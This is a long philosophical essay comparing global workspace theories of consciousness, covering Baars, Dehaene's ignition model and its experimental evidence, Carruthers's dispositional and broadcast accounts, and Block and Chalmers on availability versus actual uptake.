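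Very brief messages raise a different problem, because they may leave the workspace before any receiver can reply. The fire alarm might drive out "Zhuangzi" that quickly. Baars estimates that the shortest conscious moment lasts about a tenth of a second. But he also cites evidence that a stimulus can take half a second to become conscious, and he explains the delay as the time a message needs to build up support. On this account, the workspace would have broadcast the name without the student ever becoming conscious of it.

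When he discusses subliminal perception, however, Baars allows that a very rapid global message might be conscious for a moment and then lost, because the systems for speech and recall had no time to register it. He compares this to George Sperling's experiments, in which people briefly see items that they can't recall afterwards. If a message could be conscious without feedback, then feedback would only help it last.

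Baars could avoid that conclusion by denying that the student was conscious of the name, which would mean that broadcast alone isn't enough for consciousness. He could also say that some receivers react faster than speech and recall do, so that even a very brief message gets some response. Baars suggests that these fast reactions are possible, but he doubts that the methods of his time could decide between the two alternatives.

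## Dehaene: an actual brain-wide event that makes content available

In Baars's model, a message stays in the workspace because its receivers keep supporting it. In the version proposed by Dehaene, the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, a loop between the workspace and the system that supplied the content keeps the content there. It remains available to the other systems even if they do nothing.

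### How a content ignites

Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, describe a brain with many specialised processors and a population of "workspace neurons", cells whose long fibres connect distant regions. These neurons are spread through at least five kinds of system, which deal with perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention.

Suppose the process that searches the student's memory finds the name "Zhuangzi". Its signals excite some workspace neurons, and if attention favours the name, these neurons send back signals that strengthen the memory process, which then excites them further. Once this loop is established, the activity sustains itself, spreads to distant regions and inhibits the remaining workspace neurons. Dehaene calls this sudden transition ignition. Dehaene and Naccache say in their 2026 commentary that it occurs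 about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears.

The 2001 paper illustrates the threshold with a small simulation. A chain of processors passes activity forward, and one processor also has a two-way connection to a distant workspace. The activation a_i of each group of cells grows with

S(Σ_j w_ij a_j + s a_i + noise − θ),

where S is an S-shaped curve, w_ij is the strength of the connection from group j, s is a small connection from the group to itself, and θ is a threshold. A short burst of input travels down the whole chain but barely affects the workspace. A slightly longer burst tips both the workspace and the processors into strong, lasting activity. When the same short burst is repeated, the workspace's brief response varies from trial to trial. Dehaene and Naccache call the network a mere aid to intuition, which is fair, since it shows how a loop with a threshold behaves and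 not that the brain contains one.

In his lecture, Dehaene calls the brief responses "failed ignition" and says that they can occur without consciousness. According to Dehaene and Naccache, a conscious content must stay active long enough "for it to become accessible to multiple other processes", which they expect to take at least about a tenth of a second. Those processes must have the opportunity to use the content, but they don't have to use it. If "Zhuangzi" ignites and lasts for a fifth of a second before the fire alarm displaces it, the student is conscious of the name even if her speech, memory and planning systems never respond, but she isn't conscious of it if the alarm comes before ignition.

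### How the wording developed

Dehaene and Naccache write that once the processor holding the information has joined the workspace, the information is directly available to all the other workspace processes "in its original format". They deny that the brain has to copy it for an inner audience. VanRullen and Kanai's artificial workspace, by contrast, translates each content into every module's code.

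In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), Dehaene, Lau and Kouider call this condition global availability, or C1, and treat self-monitoring as a separate sense of consciousness, C2. They write that once people can put information into words, it is "necessarily available for sharing across mental modules and therefore conscious" in the C1 sense. They infer consciousness from availability for sharing, without requiring that any module has received the information yet.

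Their version of the fuel-light example sounds more like the uptake reading. They write that in an ordinary car all the other processors "remain uninformed and unchanged", so the car drives past petrol stations that may be on its own map. The word "unchanged" suggests that in a conscious car the other processors would change. But they say only that global availability would "allow" the improved car's modules to share information and collaborate.

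Olivia Carter and colleagues objected in a letter to *Science* that neither global availability nor self-monitoring is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that the objection assumes what it needs to prove. They suggested that human experiences may simply be representations that are "globally available and therefore reportable" and that also enter into self-monitoring. Here too, a person must be able to report the content but need not actually report it.

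In 2026, Dehaene and Naccache described conscious processing as selecting a piece of information and broadcasting it to all receiving processors, "so that any processor can read it and act on it". The broadcast must actually happen, but the processors need only be able to read the information and act on it. Dehaene and Naccache also said that being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace and become available for report, reasoning and flexible control. In 2001 they wrote mainly of amplification and access, while the later texts emphasise broadcasting, but in both cases the purpose is to make a content available.

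### Able to enter, or already inside

Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, separate contents that are in the workspace from those that could enter it but have not. Their classification depends on how strong the stimulus is and whether the person attends to it. The table follows the version in Dehaene's lecture, with two columns added for the two kinds of availability. Priming is the influence of one stimulus on how someone processes a later one.

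| State | Stimulus | Attention | Typical effects | Could attention bring it into the workspace? | Can consumers read it there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, unattended | Weak or interrupted | Absent | Very little activity, little or no priming | No | No |
| Subliminal, attended | Weak or interrupted | Present | Activity that weakens with depth but can reach meaning, short-lived priming | No | No |
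| Preconscious | Strong | Absent | Intense activity in sensory and motor processors only, priming at several levels | Yes | No |
| Conscious | Strong | Present | Lasting activity that spreads to parietal and frontal regions, ability to report | Already inside | Yes |

Dehaene and his co-authors describe preconscious information as "potentially accessible, yet not accessed". The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock found examples of this by giving people a demanding visual task and then, on a single trial, showing an unexpected stimulus somewhere else. Many people failed to notice it. In some versions, they missed a large black circle that stayed at the centre of their vision for 700 milliseconds. An unnoticed word could still influence how people later completed a word when given its beginning.

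The circle was strong enough to enter the workspace and probably would have entered if people had attended to it, but Dehaene classifies it as unconscious. He therefore rejects availability in the sense of being *able to enter* the workspace, but keeps it in the sense of being readable *once inside*.

Dehaene and Naccache had made a similar distinction in 2001 by dividing information into three sets. The first is permanently inaccessible. For example, the brain uses the lengths of nerve connections to encode the tiny difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears, and a person can't become conscious of that code. The second set is in contact with the workspace and would be amplified if the person attended to it. The third is the part of the second that is in the workspace now. The 2006 classification adds a category for subliminal stimuli, which fit neither of the first two sets.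 They aren't permanently inaccessible, because a slightly longer presentation would make them visible, but attention alone can't bring them into the workspace.

Block, like Lamme, suspects that people experience preconscious contents. As a compromise with him, Dehaene and Naccache suggested that the large second set gives people the sense of a rich visual world and that the small third set corresponds to access consciousness. This might explain why people think they experience more than they can report, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. If Block and Lamme are right, even the availability reading is too strict as an account of experience, and the uptake reading is stricter still, because a content wouldn't have to be in the workspace at all to be experienced.

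Dehaene and Naccache count a content as conscious once it enters the workspace because of what people can then do with it. They describe an experiment by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz in which people classified coloured strings as red or green after the word RED or GREEN appeared. People are normally faster when the word and the colour match. But when 75% of the pairs didn't match, people who could see the word learned to expect the other colour and became faster on the mismatched trials. They didn't do this when a mask hid the word. Seeing the word evidently made it available for planning in a way that unconscious processing did not, though the researchers could tell this only because people then used it.

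### What the experiments detect

The same difficulty affects nearly all the evidence for the theory, because availability is about what consumers *could* do, while experimenters can only record what happens. The experiments are more informative about uptake, and some of the clearest show uptake without consciousness. In 1998 Dehaene, Naccache and others asked people to judge whether numbers were larger or smaller than five, and showed them another number before each one, made invisible by a mask. When the instructions assigned larger numbers to the right hand, an invisible number above five made right-hand responses faster and activated the motor cortex before the main response. Systems for vision, number meaning and movement had all taken up a content that people didn't see. The experiment supports what Schwitzgebel's example of racist assumptions suggested, that influence on several systems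 isn't enough for consciousness.

Dehaene and Naccache predicted in 2001 that an unseen stimulus could not itself control which processes people apply to a task. Later experiments, some of which Dehaene and colleagues list in their 2017 article, found that unseen cues can prepare people for a task or inhibit a response. Dehaene now calls these effects minuscule and says that failed ignition, a small and brief activation of the prefrontal cortex, can explain them. If that explanation is right, the content has reached workspace neurons and had some influence on the systems that control behaviour, but the person is still not conscious of it, apparently because the activity doesn't last long enough to make the content widely available.

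Recordings from single neurons better show where a visible content goes. Dehaene and colleagues describe a neuron in a person's entorhinal cortex, a region important for memory, that responded selectively to the World Trade Center. When the researchers showed a picture of it for only 33 milliseconds before a mask, the neuron fired little or not at all. When they showed the picture for 66 milliseconds or longer, the neuron fired strongly only when the person recognised it. Because the response depends on what the picture shows, it is good evidence of delivery to this region and probably of uptake there. But a response in one region can't establish that many consumers received the picture.

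Recordings of the whole brain cover more regions but often reveal less about the content. In binocular rivalry, when one picture replaces the other in awareness, activity increases across frontal and parietal regions. This increase could be a response to the change itself, like the alerting system's response to anything new. To show that consumers have received this particular picture, researchers need to find activity that varies with what the picture shows. The same problem affects long-distance synchrony, in which activity in separate regions rises and falls together. Dehaene calls it a reliable signature of consciousness, "probably reflecting global broadcasting". He is right to hedge, because two regions can be synchronised without either using what the other represents.

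Awareness and use also tend to occur together. McIntosh, Rajah and Lobaugh studied people, some of whom noticed a relation between sounds and visual stimuli. Only those who noticed showed increased activity in the left prefrontal cortex and a stronger correlation between that activity and activity in distant regions. But Dehaene and Naccache report that this pattern appeared when people both became aware of the relation and started using it to guide their behaviour. The wider communication could therefore reflect awareness, use or both.

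#### Ignition without a task

In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* (2021), Claire Sergent and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people who heard sounds in noise, either while doing a task or while simply listening, with no need to use what they heard. Even without a task, the responses split into two groups about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a sound, with the same sound producing lasting activity on some trials but not on others. This late activity predicted what people reported during the task, and what they said they had been conscious of when the researchers interrupted their passive listening at random.

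During passive listening, the activity seemed to come from the same networks as during report, except for frontal regions involved in executive control. Sergent and colleagues proposed a "global playground", in which regions share a content without having a particular task for it. Their experiment is good evidence that ignition doesn't require a task, which is a problem for the view that a content must guide a decision or report to be conscious. But it doesn't rule out silent uptake, because the split in the recordings doesn't show whether the sound changed anything in memory, planning or other consumers.

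#### Memory without sustained activity

In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (2017), Darinka Trübutschek and colleagues flashed a target, masked it and asked people to report its location several seconds later. People did better than chance even on trials in which they said they had seen nothing. When people had seen the target, magnetic recordings showed a lasting change in frontal brain rhythms, and the researchers could decode the target's location from activity further back in the brain. On the unseen trials, this activity vanished during the delay. The researchers propose that the location survived as temporary changes in the connections between neurons, from which the brain could later recover it.

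If they are right, consumers weren't receiving or taking up the location while it was stored this way, even though people used it later. Later use therefore doesn't show that a content was in the workspace earlier. The result also challenges the claim that people need consciousness to hold information over time. Dehaene and Naccache had limited this claim to information that neurons represent actively, and allowed that unseen stimuli might leave silent traces. But in 2017 Dehaene and colleagues acknowledged that unconscious information decays more slowly than researchers first expected.

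#### The COGITATE test

The COGITATE Consortium brought together supporters of Dehaene's theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. The two sides agreed on predictions before testing them. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025) reports results from 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

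Some of the results suggest delivery. Part of the frontal cortex carried information about what people were seeing, and synchrony between frontal and early visual areas depended on the content. This is better evidence than a general increase in synchrony, because it links the signal to the particular thing people saw. But it doesn't show that many consumers take up the content, since the frontal cortex isn't representative of all the systems that could use visual information.

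Other results went against the theory. Its supporters had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, but the second ignition was generally missing. Prefrontal activity also contained only limited information about some features of what people saw, although Dehaene still lists a complete neural code for conscious contents among the theory's predictions. Recordings can miss information that is present in the brain, so these gaps aren't decisive, but the evidence for delivery is incomplete even for pictures in plain view.

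A defender can explain the missing second ignition by suggesting that people weren't conscious of the moment when a picture disappeared, since their task didn't depend on it. Dehaene also holds that conscious access needn't last as long as the stimulus. But people presumably kept seeing a face for most of the time it was there. If ignition lasted only a fraction of that time, either they were conscious of the face for only part of it or the face stayed available after ignition had ended. The second option would weaken the connection between ignition and availability, and would be hard to reconcile with the 2001 requirement that neurons actively represent conscious information.

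### What the theory requires

Dehaene's theory is best classed as a version of the availability reading that also explains how contents become available. In a human brain, ignition is an actual event, so being conscious of a content doesn't depend only on what would happen if the person attended to it. Once the content has ignited, however, the definitions require only that consumers be able to use it. Dehaene and Naccache credit a language model with global availability while saying that ignition in it "remains to be fully demonstrated". They therefore seem to treat ignition as the way brains make contents available, and perhaps as good evidence of availability, but not as part of its definition.

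Dehaene says in his lecture that ignited workspace neurons also send signals back to all processors. If those signals carry the content, ignition satisfies the delivery reading as well. But in an early simulation he describes, the workspace controls a task in which people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word. Its signals amplify the colour processor and suppress the word processor, so the two receive different instructions rather than copies of the same content. The theory therefore implies that processors receive something from the workspace, but not that every consumer receives the conscious content.

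It is even less clear whether ignition involves uptake, because some workspace neurons are located in the systems that consume the content. When workspace neurons in a motor region respond to "Zhuangzi", we could say either that the motor system has taken up the name, or that the workspace extends into the motor region and the rest of the motor system hasn't yet responded. Dehaene and Naccache say that the workspace has no sharp anatomical boundary and that its outline changes as processors join and leave, so anatomy alone won't settle which description is right. If every workspace neuron counts as part of a consumer, widespread ignition automatically involves widespread uptake, and the availability and uptake readings will rarely differ when applied to a human brain. But if workspace neurons count separately, a content can ignite without changing the consumers at all.

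The evidence is weakest for the definition's central claim, that an ignited content is available to many consumers at once. A spoken report shows that speech could use the content, but not that planning or movement could have used it at that moment. Experimenters could test this by showing people a word and only then telling them, at random, whether to say it, draw it or press a key according to its meaning. If people did well whichever task came up, the word would probably have been available to all the systems involved, although only some of them used it on each trial.

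But the instruction might itself bring the word into the workspace. Dehaene and colleagues note that conscious access can occur long after a stimulus has gone. A preconscious word might therefore pass the test even though no consumer could have read it from the workspace beforehand. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the word had already triggered ignition when the instruction arrived, perhaps with the trial-by-trial method that Sergent and colleagues used on people who were only listening.

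## Carruthers: from dispositions to global broadcasting

Dehaene's definitions require that many systems be able to use a content, but they don't explain how an ability that no system is exercising could affect what a person experiences. The philosopher Peter Carruthers tried to explain this in his first theory of phenomenal consciousness, which isn't a workspace theory. In *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000), he argued that an experience is conscious because it is available to a system that could form a thought about it. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he instead identified conscious experience with a kind of content that the brain broadcasts globally.

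Summaries often conflate the two theories. Closer To Truth's *Carruthers's First-Order Representationalism* describes a "dispositionalist" global workspace model. It says the 2000 book claims that a perceptual state is conscious if a range of consumers are disposed to take it as input, whether or not any of them does. This would clearly state the availability reading, but it is hard to reconcile with the book's ninth chapter, where whether a state is conscious depends on one particular consumer.

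### A thought that need not occur

A first-order state represents the world or the body, while a higher-order thought, such as the thought that one is seeing red, is about one of the thinker's own mental states. Higher-order theories use such thoughts to explain why some perception is unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001) gives the example of D.F., a patient with damage to both temporal lobes. She can only guess at the orientation of a slot, yet she posts a letter through it almost normally. Her brain must represent the slot's angle, but she doesn't seem to experience it. Higher-order theorists conclude that a state is conscious when the person is in some way aware of being in it.

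David Rosenthal, the main defender of "actualist" higher-order theory, holds that a state is conscious only when it is the object of an actual higher-order thought, which is usually unconscious itself. Carruthers objects that this requires far too many thoughts. Someone looking down on a city from a tower block seems to experience trees, roads, buildings, moving cars and pedestrians all at once. On Rosenthal's theory, she would need a separate thought about each aspect, or a few enormously complicated ones, and it's hard to see what purpose they would serve or why the brain would use so much energy on them.

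Carruthers therefore requires only that a percept be *able* to cause such a thought. In a shorter statement of the theory, he describes two short-term stores that receive the output of perception. One store, N, guides the details of movement, and its contents are unconscious. The other, C, passes its contents to systems for reasoning and forming beliefs, and to a "mindreading" system that people use to understand minds, including their own. Anything in C can cause a thought about itself if circumstances call for one. Because these thoughts needn't occur, C can hold as much detail as experience seems to contain.

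The argument of Carruthers, in *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, the book's ninth chapter, can be set out as follows:

1. A phenomenally conscious percept represents itself as an experience as well as representing the world.
2. What a state represents depends partly on what its consumers can do with it.
3. The contents of C are available to a mindreading system that can recognise experiences as experiences.
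4. So the percepts in C already represent themselves as experiences, even when the mindreading system isn't thinking about them.

On this view, a percept of red in C has two contents, "red" and "seems red", and the second gives the experience its feel. Carruthers therefore also calls the view dual-content theory.

An actualist can resist the objection about numbers by denying that experience is so rich. On a view inspired by Dennett, people find detail whenever they check and so wrongly assume it's always there, as with Schwitzgebel's refrigerator light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the objection hasn't refuted actualism, which seems right given how much people fail to notice in experiments on inattention. But Carruthers has a second argument that doesn't depend on richness. If a consumer's abilities are enough to give a percept its second content, an actual thought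 adds nothing. His case for dispositions therefore rests mainly on the second premise.

### How consumers could fix a content

Consumer semantics is the view that a state's content depends partly on what the systems that receive it can do with it. Carruthers illustrates it with someone who hears a forecaster say that the afternoon will be cold and wet, and believes her. The listener's belief has the form P & Q, where P is that it will be cold and Q is that it will be wet, even if she never infers Q. But it has this form partly because she is disposed to infer each of P and Q from it. Carruthers gives special weight to immediate inferences, so on his view she needn't be disposed to infer every logical consequence, such as ¬(¬P ∨ ¬Q).

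Carruthers applies the same idea to perception. A percept of a ripe tomato carries information about the tomato's surface, but just as much about the pattern it produces on the retina. If content depended only on what causes a state, it would be hard to say why the percept represents the tomato and not the retinal pattern. He answers that the perceiver's thoughts and actions are directed at the tomato.

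Carruthers next adds a mindreading system. Between the ages of about three and four, or perhaps earlier, children come to understand that things can look different from how they are. A child who could already judge "that's red" can then judge "that seems red" on the same grounds. He claims that this new ability changes the content of all her colour percepts at once, including those she never thinks about. The new content is as fine-grained as the old, so it distinguishes many more shades than she has words or concepts for.

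His best evidence that consumers can change perceptual content comes from people who wear lenses that turn the visual field upside down. At first they see everything inverted and move clumsily, but if they can walk around and act, they eventually see things the right way up, even while sitting quietly and thinking about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of blind people who wear a device that converts a camera's image into a pattern of touch on the back or tongue. After controlling the camera for a while, they perceive objects moving in the space in front of them rather than only a tickling on the skin.

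These cases suggest that a percept can have a content that no consumer is currently using. However, people adapt only through actual use, so the cases provide little evidence about a consumer that has never taken anything up. They also don't show that the consumers' abilities are part of what makes the content what it is. Practice may have changed processing within the visual system, and that change could be why the world looks upright. Carruthers says that everything on the input side stays the same, which is true of the lenses but much harder to establish for the brain.

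### One consumer instead of many

The 2000 theory requires availability to a single consumer, the mindreading system. Carruthers says that if Freud had been right about the unconscious, it would probably have had its own capacity to think about experiences, and each person would then have had a second set of phenomenally conscious experiences that she couldn't report. He thinks Freud was almost completely wrong, but he accepts this strange implication. He considers also requiring that contents be available for reasoning, memory or report, but rejects this because it "adds nothing" to the explanation of feel.

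A percept can therefore be conscious on his early theory but not on the workspace readings, or the reverse. If a hub passed the sight of a tomato to the mindreading system alone, the percept would be conscious on the 2000 theory but not on the availability, delivery or uptake readings. If an animal had no mindreading system but its percepts were available to memory, planning and movement, they could be conscious on the availability reading but would not be on the 2000 theory. Carruthers accepted at the time that there was little reason to think any creatures besides humans had phenomenally conscious states.

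Still, a workspace theorist could borrow the argument about dispositions. If one consumer's unexercised abilities can help determine what a percept is like now, presumably the abilities of many consumers can too.

### Can an idle ability affect how things feel?

Carruthers raises the main objection himself. The feel of an experience seems to be categorical, meaning the experience actually has it now, whereas a disposition concerns what would happen in certain circumstances. It is therefore unclear how a thought that never occurs could give a percept its present feel. The account also seems to get the order of explanation wrong, since someone who thinks "what a vivid experience!" surely thinks so because the experience is already vivid.

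He answers by returning to the weather example. The listener who infers that it will be wet does so *because* she already believed that it would be cold and wet, even though her general readiness to make such inferences helps give the belief its content. Similarly, an experience can cause a thought about its vividness even if the readiness to have such thoughts helps make it an experience of that kind. This may sound like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Carruthers concedes that his account can't explain why, in general, such experiences lead to such thoughts, which would require describing the mechanism, but it can explain why a particular person had a particular thought.

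Rosenthal objected in 2005 that merely being disposed to think about a state doesn't make anyone aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies, which it traces to Carruthers. One is that the percept's second content already makes the person aware of the experience. The other is that people are, in an ordinary sense, aware of things they have never considered, such as that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. Only the first reply helps Carruthers. The zebra example shows awareness without the kind of consciousness he needs to explain, because the fact about zebras wasn't part of anyone's experience before they thought about it.

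Mark Rowlands (2001) and Jehle and Kriegel (2006) attacked the idea behind that reply. They argued that if having the second content is just being disposed to cause certain thoughts, calling it a content doesn't make it any more categorical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this objection assumes that feels are intrinsic, irreducible properties, which Carruthers denies. The objection would also count against any theory that explains consciousness through content and causal role, such as Michael Tye's, which requires that perceptual states be poised to affect belief and reasoning.

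The objection applies widely, but that doesn't make it wrong. The objector only has to hold that two people can't differ in what they experience at a given moment unless something different is happening in them at that moment. She can hold this without believing in irreducible feels.

Suppose two people look at the same tomato and have the same brain activity. In one of them, the connection between C and the mindreading system is intact but idle. In the other, a surgeon has just cut it. On the 2000 theory, only the first person's percept has a feel. Carruthers can fairly reply that their brains do differ, since dispositions normally have a physical basis, which here is the connection. The objector will say that a connection carrying no signal can't affect how the tomato looks now.

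Introspection can't settle this, because once the first person checks how the tomato seems to her, she is using the connection. The comparison with belief doesn't settle it either. It makes a good case that an unexercised ability can help determine what a state *represents*, but a belief can be conjunctive without feeling like anything in particular. Carruthers also needs the claim that representing something as an experience is all there is to its feeling like something, and the weather example won't persuade someone who doubts that claim.

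### Why Carruthers changed his mind

In *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism* (2017), Carruthers defends first-order theories, including Baars's, against his own earlier attack. His reasons for the change don't include the objection about dispositions.

Carruthers had relied on two arguments, both of which also appear in his *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*. The first concerns concepts that people apply to their experiences simply by recognising those experiences. Carruthers compares using these concepts to the skill of someone who has learned to sort newly hatched chicks into As and Bs by handling them, without knowing that the As are male. He used to think that people could recognise their experiences in this way only if the experiences had higher-order contents for the concepts to pick out. The second argument was that first-order theories can accommodate the difference between conscious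 and unconscious perception but can't really explain it.

By 2017 he thought that neither argument worked, according to passages from the paper that Closer To Truth quotes. He relied instead on the empirical evidence that conscious experience occurs together with the global broadcasting of first-order contents. The simplest explanation of this doesn't mention higher-order contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still prefers the dispositional version of higher-order theory to the actualist one. Opponents of the availability reading therefore can't treat his change of mind as a concession that dispositions are too weak to explain experience.

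In 2000 Carruthers held that the ability to think about experiences made them conscious. He now uses that ability to explain why people find consciousness so puzzling. His main argument for saying that consciousness *is* global broadcasting, and doesn't merely accompany it, is that the theory can explain this puzzlement (quoted in Dylan Black's *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, 2020). A person can think of an experience simply as "this", using a concept with no built-in connection to anything physical. She can then imagine a zombie, a being physically just like her but without *this*, and conclude that science has left something out.

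### The broadcast happens, but the response is optional

Carruthers summarised the later theory in a series of blog posts in January 2020. In *The Global Workspace*, he identifies phenomenal consciousness with "globally broadcast nonconceptual" information, which is more fine-grained than any concept. The meaning of a sentence can enter the workspace along with its sound, but he thinks only the sound and other fine-grained detail make up the experience. On this theory, there is something it is like for the student to have "Zhuangzi" in mind only because of the accompanying imagery, such as the imagined sound of the name. What she knows about the philosopher may affect the imagery, but it isn't part of the experience.

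Carruthers, like Dehaene, treats broadcasting as an actual event, but he describes its result as availability. Contents that enter the workspace are "thereby" available for report, planning, inference and long-term memory. Like Sergent and colleagues, he stresses that the brain activity that distinguishes conscious perception doesn't depend on an outward response. This doesn't rule out uptake that produces no such response.

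His wording leaves open whether the consumers must receive the content. "Available for report" describes a task, and a content could be available for it because the speech system already has the content but isn't reporting it. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, another post in the series, he refers to the systems that contents are broadcast *to*, which suggests delivery. But he also says that contents are "made available to executive systems", which doesn't require delivery. The later theory fits the delivery reading at least as well as the availability reading, though he never makes uptake a condition.

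One of Carruthers's remarks suggests an argument against the uptake reading. He rejects Dennett's phrase "fame in the brain" because fame comes in degrees, whereas even the faintest experience is definitely like something. Uptake also comes in degrees, since a content can change more or fewer consumers, and change each of them more or less. A theorist could set a minimum amount of uptake, but any precise figure would look arbitrary. Entry to the workspace, if it really is all or nothing, provides a threshold that isn't arbitrary.

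This argument depends on the claim that experience itself has no degrees. A reader of the second post objected that no physical process is perfectly sharp, and that even a light switch takes time to work. That is true, but a steep transition might be sharp enough for Carruthers's purposes. A more serious worry is that the faintest experiences may seem definite just because people consider only the ones they notice.

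The later theory also weakens his old case against actual higher-order thoughts. Carruthers now says that people are conscious of the gist of a scene and of some individual items, while the rest stays unconscious until attention selects it. If so, the person in the tower block might need only a few higher-order thoughts. The number of thoughts that actualism requires is then less of a problem, though this doesn't show that actualism is true.

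The objection about idle abilities has less force against the later theory, because conscious percepts are currently being broadcast and unconscious ones are not. The objection returns if we imagine two people whose workspaces send the same signals to the same consumers, but the second person's consumers temporarily cannot use them. The same content is broadcast in both people, but it is available for report and planning only in the first. Carruthers describes conscious content both as broadcast and as available, and these descriptions now give different answers about whether the second person has the experience. He might reply that once we have described the signals and the abilities, there is no further fact about whether she has it. He says something very similar about animals.

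### Which consumers count

In *The problem of animal consciousness*, a set of workshop slides, Carruthers (2017) lists what makes up the human form of global broadcasting: verbal report, higher-order awareness, executive function, long-term memory and sustained emotional reactions. Executive function includes selecting, rehearsing and inhibiting actions, directing attention and searching memory. For healthy adults, he doesn't have to decide which of these are essential, because he thinks a broadcast either reaches the whole set or doesn't occur. Other animals have some of these systems in simpler forms and lack others.

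Carruthers rejects the proposal that an animal's state is conscious if it resembles human broadcasting more than it resembles unconscious human perception. He compares this to defining colours. We can define red as any shade closer to a typical red than to a typical yellow, but this doesn't work with blue in place of yellow, because many shades aren't much like either red or blue. An animal's state might likewise be unlike both human broadcasting and any unconscious human state. There are also many ways to measure the resemblance, and one animal may be closer to us in memory while another is closer in planning. Since he thinks that experience can't come in degrees, he concludes that no fact settles which of these animals are conscious, and that any boundary would be our choice.

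If he is right, then outside the human case there is no fact to discover about how many consumers a workspace needs, or which ones. This would explain why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's "sufficiently many" is so hard to make precise. It would also mean that two theorists who agreed about everything a system does could set different requirements without either being mistaken.

Black objects that the argument proves too much. Humans also differ in their abilities, so by the same reasoning no fact would settle whether another person is conscious. Carruthers partly accepts this, saying in reply to comments on *The Negative Semantic Argument* that there is no fact of the matter about whether infants, young children and some adults with brain damage are conscious. He can say that ordinary adults are similar enough to one another to count as conscious on any reasonable weighting of the consumers.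 Black reports that Carruthers concedes this for any animals that are similar enough to us.

This reply deals with small differences between people, but it doesn't make the rest easier to accept. One commenter mentioned people who, because of brain damage, can no longer understand or communicate with language but still perceive their surroundings. Carruthers replied that our intuitions about such people carry no weight without a theory of what our concepts of experience pick out. His reply is consistent, but anyone more confident that these people feel pain than that the theory is true will take the case as evidence against his version of the theory.

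Other supporters of workspace theory look for a core that humans share with animals. Black notes that Baars and Dehaene both attribute consciousness to other species, and suggests that they must mean a set of functions and consumers that isn't uniquely human. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* also rejects the idea that there is nothing to discover beyond healthy adults, and suggests that science is more likely to lead us to accept degrees of phenomenal consciousness.

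Carruthers's reason for not settling on a smaller core, as Black quotes him, is that availability to "systems for reflective higher-order awareness and discursive thought" does the explaining. These systems are close to the mindreading system that he singled out in 2000. But in the later theory they explain why people are *puzzled* by their experiences. Someone who lost the ability to wonder about her pains would stop being puzzled by them, but there is little reason to think that they would stop hurting. The puzzlement therefore doesn't give him a good reason to give these systems more weight than memory, planning or the control of action.

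## Whether availability without uptake could be enough

Carruthers tried to explain how an unexercised ability could affect an experience. Other philosophers have argued for availability from examples in which people seem to experience things without doing anything with them. They look for a property that these experiences share with the ones people act on, and the obvious candidate is that people *could* act on both.

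### The argument from unused experiences

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls a state access conscious if its content is "poised" for use in reasoning and the rational control of action and speech. He doesn't require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. A content can be poised for a use that never comes, so this sounds like the availability reading. But Block also writes that a content becomes access conscious by reaching an "Executive System" in charge of action and speech, and that its status depends on what this system is disposed to do with it. This account requires both delivery to one central system and a disposition in that system. According to Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Consciousness*, Block has since loosened the definition to availability to a broad range of higher cognitive systems, such as those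 for planning, verbal report and forming memories. This is very close to the availability reading, although Block offers it as a definition of access, not of experience.

The philosopher David Chalmers extends the idea to experience. In *Availability* (1997), a reply to Block, he looks for a kind of access that always accompanies experience, and proposes "direct availability for global control". A content has this property when it is directly available to guide a wide range of behaviour, especially deliberate behaviour. The word "directly" excludes contents that a person could retrieve only with work. Chalmers says the condition requires accessibility, not access. He also says it explains which contents people experience, but not why there is any experience.

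His argument can be set out as follows:

1. People can normally reason from, talk about and act on what they experience.
2. They also experience things that they aren't currently reasoning from, talking about or acting on.
3. Those unused contents are still directly available for all these purposes.
4. So direct availability accompanies experience whether or not anyone uses the content, and actual use does not.

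Block's example of a pneumatic drill illustrates the second premise. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a deafening drill is digging up the street outside, and has been for some time. Block thinks she experienced the noise all along but it became access conscious only at noon. Chalmers replies that the noise was directly available the whole time, but she hadn't yet accessed it.

A defender of the uptake reading can agree that she heard the drill before noon. To realise that the noise *has been* going on, she needs some memory of it, so her memory system had probably taken it up. She may also have been raising her voice to be heard over it. The example is good evidence that experience doesn't require deliberate use, but it isn't a case of availability without uptake. The second premise has the same limitation, since a person's systems may have changed in response to a content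 she isn't using.

Chalmers could answer that these changes result from hearing the drill. Memory can't have stored a sound the instant it arrives, and it would be odd if she heard nothing until storage was complete. But someone who accepts a short delay between entry and experience won't find this odd, so the example doesn't show that availability is enough.

Two other theories use similar language. Michael Tye's PANIC theory identifies conscious experience with "poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content". A poised content is ready to affect what a person believes and wants, but it needn't affect either. Jesse Prinz, whom Block quotes in a later paper, holds that perceptual representations at an intermediate level of processing become conscious when attention makes them "available to working memory". Block equates working memory, the small store that holds information for immediate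 use, with the workspace. If he is right, Prinz's condition concerns contents that are ready to enter the workspace, before any consumer can use them there. But attention must already have selected them, so the large black circle that Mack and Rock's inattentive viewers missed doesn't meet the condition.

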